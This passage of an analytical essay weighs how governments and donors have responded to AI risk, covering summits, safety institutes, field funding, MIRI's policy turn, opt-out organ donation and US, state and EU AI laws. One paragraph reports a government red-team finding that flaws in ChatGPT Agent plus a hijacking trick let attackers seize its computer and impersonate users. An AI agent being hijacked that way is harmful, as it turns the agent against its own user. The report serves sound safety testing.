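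The ozone talks also began weakly. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required countries to cooperate on research but set no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol followed only two years later. Bletchley could have led to a similar agreement on AI, but three years have passed, and after Seoul the summits moved away from limits on dangerous models.

### The United States and China

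Rival great powers can still agree to a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, after negotiators added a clause that let it finish factories already in its five-year plan.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and they ended without a joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed a catastrophic risk of AI, but it was easy to make because it didn't require either country to slow its AI development.

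In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai. China's proposal seems more compatible with a treaty, but hosting the organization would also increase China's influence, and China had declined to sign the Seoul statement on severe risks.

Sunstein's explanation of the Montreal Protocol suggests why progress is slow. The United States had good reason to cut its CFCs even if other countries didn't cut theirs, whereas in James Miller's account of the AI race, neither country has a good reason to slow down alone.

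### What the safety institutes can and can't do

The government bodies that test advanced models have done more practical work than the summits. Britain set up an AI task force in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the standards agency NIST, with initial funding of about $10 million. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

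Both governments have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments.

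The American institute changed more than the British one. CAISI still tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the government also expects it to promote the industry whose products it tests. The British institute continued its research on how people could lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for work on alignment.

Both bodies get access to some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In late 2024, for instance, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

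Such testing can lead a developer to change its product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

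The case is good evidence that outsiders can find dangers a developer has missed, but weak evidence of what happens when a fix is slow or against the developer's commercial interests, since this repair took a day and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make it. Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or withdraw a product. A US executive order of June 2026 called for government access to top models before release, but through a voluntary framework.

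### Did people start earlier, try harder and spend more?

Muehlhauser wanted more effort to go into surviving AGI than into smartphones, but in 2014 MIRI counted fewer than five full-time "Friendly AI" researchers in the world.

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical work and the rest in policy and other nontechnical work. Comparing this with Muehlhauser's 2014 figure would overstate the field's growth, at more than 200-fold, because the two use different definitions. Muehlhauser counted "Friendly AI" research, which meant mainly the theory of how to give a self-improving AI good goals. McAleese counted a much wider range of work, including testing current models for dangerous abilities and drafting policy. Muehlhauser's definition would put the 2025 figure far below 1,100, and his own figure would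 have been higher if it had included this other work.

Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, raised its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It started funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when talent and clear ideas about what to do were scarce.

One of its early grants, $250,000 in 2019, went to some students connected with a Stanford group for a side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first class had five fellows. The program, now called MATS, trains around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security, some at large AI companies and government institutes.

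A few people did start early, but spending on AI safety is still far below spending on smartphones. Apple alone spends more than $30 billion a year on research and development, about 200 times what Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety in 2025. The comparison is rough, since Apple makes more than phones, and developers, governments and other donors also fund safety work. But those other funders would together have to spend tens of billions of dollars a year to match Apple.

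Money can't quickly buy experienced people either. Coefficient Giving notes that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a big AI company.

### A forecaster who funded the response

Muehlhauser joined Coefficient Giving in 2015, according to his staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*. In a late-2020 account of the funder's AI governance grants, he cited as inspiration a task force that two American foundations funded as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, to study what might happen to its nuclear weapons. After a briefing on the resulting report, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar introduced a program to help secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the program had helped eliminate more than 7,600 warheads.

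Muehlhauser's choice of this example is striking, because elites received a warning and acted on it effectively. But the senators had a clear task, while Muehlhauser was much less sure what would help with AI. He thought tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He didn't know whether achieving many such goals would make things better or worse.

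Muehlhauser's grants also make his pessimism harder to test, because he has spent years trying to prevent the outcome he forecast. In 2013 he asked whether elites would handle AI well *without special efforts*. His grants are special efforts, so a success that depended on them can't show that elites would have handled AI well without them.

Failure would be easier to interpret, because if the response falls short even with this help, it would probably have done worse without it, unless the help itself did harm. Oliver Habryka's suspicion about policy work applies to grants too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, partly to influence its approach to safety, and OpenAI later became one of the leading competitors in the race.

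A few worried people raised money and built a field, which counts in civilization's favor, since philanthropists are part of civilization too. This competence is fragile, though, because so much of it depends on a few donors. Muehlhauser's own role has narrowed since July 2026, when he began handing over American AI policy to a new colleague (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). His renamed team now concentrates on AI governance and international policy.

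### Why MIRI turned to governments

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had concluded in 2020 that a research program begun in 2017 had largely failed, and by 2024 they thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to align smarter-than-human AI in time. Some of them had also been surprised by how capable GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were.

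The public and politicians had surprised MIRI more pleasantly. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was, and senators took notes. MIRI decided to work for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't go that far, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. One dissenter within MIRI argued that research was still what it did best, and that regulators and companies needed stronger technical evidence more than public campaigns.

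In 2014, Muehlhauser doubted both the science and the politics. Ten years later, MIRI was more pessimistic about the science but a little more hopeful about the politics. It still expected its policy work to fail, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. MIRI announced its policy plan between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, when governments were paying the most attention to catastrophic risk. No summit since has brought the agreement it wants any closer.

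## Laws, measured by Muehlhauser's list of twelve policies

Muehlhauser's chief example of incompetence in 2014 was the failure to adopt opt-out organ donation, which treats adults as donors after death unless they have objected. Any country could pass such a law alone, without waiting for a treaty. In the essay on MIRI's website, he listed "bothering to switch" among the things civilization routinely fails at. The well-connected people at his meeting had thought the switch was obviously right but politically impossible.

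### What happened to organ donation

Several governments have switched to opt-out organ donation since then. Wales did so in 2015, England and the Netherlands in 2020, Scotland in 2021 and Northern Ireland in 2023 (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, 2026). Ireland's switch took effect in June 2025 (Department of Health, *Minister for Health announces the commencement of Part 2*, 2025). Swiss voters approved opt-out in 2022, and it should start six months after a new register opens in early 2027 (Federal Office of Public Health, *Organ and tissue donor register*). The United States still asks donors to opt in.

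So the people at the meeting were wrong about the politics, and they may have been wrong about the benefits too. Much of the enthusiasm for opt-out goes back to a 2003 comparison of European countries, in which about 98% of people counted as consenting under opt-out and about 15% under opt-in. But those figures count people who hadn't objected, who may still not become donors. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) reviewed the evidence and concluded that actual donation and transplant rates were also higher under opt-out, though it called the default one factor among many.

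Later studies have been less encouraging. In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales from before they switched to opt-out until 2022. The odds of donation were rising by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed that growth to the switch. After allowing for this trend and the pandemic, they found no gain from switching. Their best estimate was a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise.

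Switching to opt-out may also reduce living donation. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. On average, switching added 1.2 deceased donors per million people a year (about 7%), which could easily be chance. It also went with 4.6 fewer living donors per million, a drop of 29%. A deceased donor supplies roughly 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys and a living donor only one, so if we take the averages at face value and treat all the living donors as kidney donors, opt-out gained about two kidneys per million people and lost four or five. Their surveys and experiments suggested this may happen because people who live under opt-out are more likely to think the shortage is solved.

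The averages combine very different results. Wales gained about five deceased donors per million, while England lost about three, though England switched in the first months of the pandemic. Five years on, Jansen and colleagues found that English families agreed to donation in 57% of cases, down from 69% in 2020. Dutch families agreed more often after the switch, but the government had also asked every adult to register a choice, and 31% registered a refusal. Consent among all potential Dutch donors rose only from about 34% to 36% (two labels in the study's table seem to be swapped).

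Families are a large part of the explanation. In England relatives can still refuse, and they do in more than half of the cases where the law presumes consent. According to McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, legislators deliberately made the law soft so that the state wouldn't appear to be taking organs. Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026), in *Opt In?*, studied 94 countries and found that opt-out goes with more donation only where officials enforce it strictly and families have little power to veto it.

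Muehlhauser's example has therefore held up badly, because governments did act and because the answer that nobody in the room thought worth debating was less certain than it looked. The governments' action is only mildly reassuring about their competence, since several of them adopted the visible part of the policy and left out the part that seems to make it work.

### Twelve ideas for American policy

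In April 2023 Muehlhauser published twelve ideas for US policy that he guessed would reduce existential risk from AI. He called them tentative, said many experts opposed each one, and warned that any of them could do more harm than good. He also thought the United States generally over-regulates. Counting how many of the ideas governments have adopted can therefore show how responsive governments are, but it can't show whether adopting them was wise.

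The table pairs each idea with an American measure that comes close to it, or did for a while.

| Idea | Status by December 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Partly | General rule on model weights, issued January 2025 and dropped that May; used case by case in June 2026 |
| Security features on chips | Proposed in 2025 | Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks |
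| Tracking chips, licensing large clusters | Partly, then withdrawn | Biden's October 2023 order made owners report large clusters; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Licensing frontier models | Absent in law | June 2026 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement |
| Information security rules | Partly | California SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| Testing with independent audit | Partly | Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
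| Funding for alignment research | Partly | National Science Foundation grants for safe AI systems, from 2023 |
| Funding for defensive security research | Partly | The AI Cyber Challenge, a Defense Department contest, 2023–2025 |
| Antitrust safe harbor for safety work | Apparently absent | In September 2026 Amodei still called some coordination legally difficult |
| Incident reporting | In force in one state | California SB 53, January 2026; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 |
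| Clearer liability | Partly | California AB 316, January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy |
| Means of rapid shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 | California SB 1047 |

Only incident reporting is clearly in force, and no federal law requires it. Some of the "partly" ratings are generous. The Defense Department's contest, for example, was about finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software, while Muehlhauser mainly wanted to stop people from stealing dangerous models. The ideas that have advanced furthest mostly require developers to disclose information. Those that would let a government refuse permission in advance, or shut down a computing cluster in an emergency, have failed or lapsed.

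### What the states require

California nearly adopted several of the ideas in one bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 over opposition from OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them before release, be able to shut them down, report incidents within 72 hours, and accept some liability for catastrophic harm.

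Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A policy seems to have had a similar effect on organ donation, where people became less willing to donate once they thought it had solved the shortage. Newsom also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

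Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only large models, so that limit can't have been his whole objection. The new law left out the mandatory testing, the shutdown requirement and the liability, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law still requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company protects its model weights. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

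The law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The state can fine a company that breaks its published framework. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have used this process to drop its commitment to pause, so the law does little to hold a developer to a promise that has become burdensome.

SB 53's reporting rule is narrow too. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Muehlhauser wanted regulators to hear about close calls as well as harm, but the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An attack like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk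 of catastrophe.

Newsom's worry about smaller models was fair. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Unless the law counts operations he left out, its definition excludes some of the most capable models in the world. California officials have until January 1, 2027, to recommend whether to change the definition.

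New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day. Its original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other state requires this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will check compliance, so they should catch a company that ignores its own rules, but perhaps not one whose rules are too weak. They begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to publish a safety framework starts then too, and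 that the three states have in effect set a national standard. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What the federal government did

Congress has not replaced these laws with a national one, but some politicians have tried to remove them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Sneha Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode and campaigned for the California and New York laws. In May 2026 she told the podcast host Qureshi that attempts in Congress had so far been held off by an odd alliance that included social conservatives, actors, AI safety advocates and mothers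 who had lost children to AI companions.

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly without a new law. An executive order that month included a voluntary system that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

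Two of Muehlhauser's ideas, export controls on models and licensing, now exist in improvised form, whereas he pictured a general rule with a published threshold. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its system. The withdrawal is good evidence that a government will interrupt a leading company's business. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials would do the same to another company, or over a danger less important to national security.

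Export controls on chips are older and have a clearer record. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls cost American companies sales, so they are a fair test of whether a measure lasts when it is expensive. The controls survived, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

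In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

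The government has a serious argument, since elected leaders are supposed to decide how the military fights, and the appeals court's majority accepted that a supplier able to influence its models after selling them could be a security risk. But Muehlhauser feared a race in which restraint puts a company at a disadvantage, and here the government added to that disadvantage. Other developers now have a reason not to ask for limits they might otherwise have requested.

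### Europe's stricter law

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties and a wider reach than the American state laws. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

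A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. It was due in May 2025 and came out that July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to everyone who sells in Europe. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months.

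Muehlhauser wrote his list for the United States, so the European law doesn't change the table. In practice, the law may matter more than some of the table's entries, because American companies want European customers.

### Too weak or too early

Critics who want stronger laws can point to how much the states dropped. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047, and Revanur conceded to Qureshi that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. She thinks the main benefit is that states are building the capacity to regulate, which they could use quickly if the federal government fails to act. She also expects each law to make the next one easier, and Illinois later adopted the audits that California hadn't. But Illinois gave companies until 2028 to prepare, and some forecasters expect AI that can do most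 knowledge work by then.

Others think governments are moving too soon. In its statement on the veto, California's main business lobby said that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's lead (CalChamber 2024). Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI plan, made a subtler case to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on AI and other global problems. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. But he thinks nobody yet understands the shape of the long-term problem, and that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early rules are hard to undo and may lock in a bad arrangement. He also thinks an AI is unlikely to go rogue and decide to harm people, so waiting seems less risky to him than to Muehlhauser.

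Organ donation gives Ball's argument some support, since an obvious improvement had a drawback that few people had looked for. The argument is weaker against laws like SB 53, which mostly produce information and require officials to review their definitions every year. Such rules would help people understand the problem. His warning has more force against a permanent licensing system or a federal practice that nobody outside the government can examine.

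### Muehlhauser's verdict

Of the measures that Muehlhauser later counted as arguable progress, the European code, then still a draft, is now finished and backed by fines, but chip controls and company promises have weakened.

Because he thought political will was most lacking, he wanted people who believe the danger is extreme to argue for that view loudly and often. But he doubted that argument alone could get very far while the evidence was so unclear, AI had automated so little of the economy, and its failures had killed so few people. If he is right, the most demanding laws may have to wait for worse failures, which is dangerous with a technology that may allow only a few tries.
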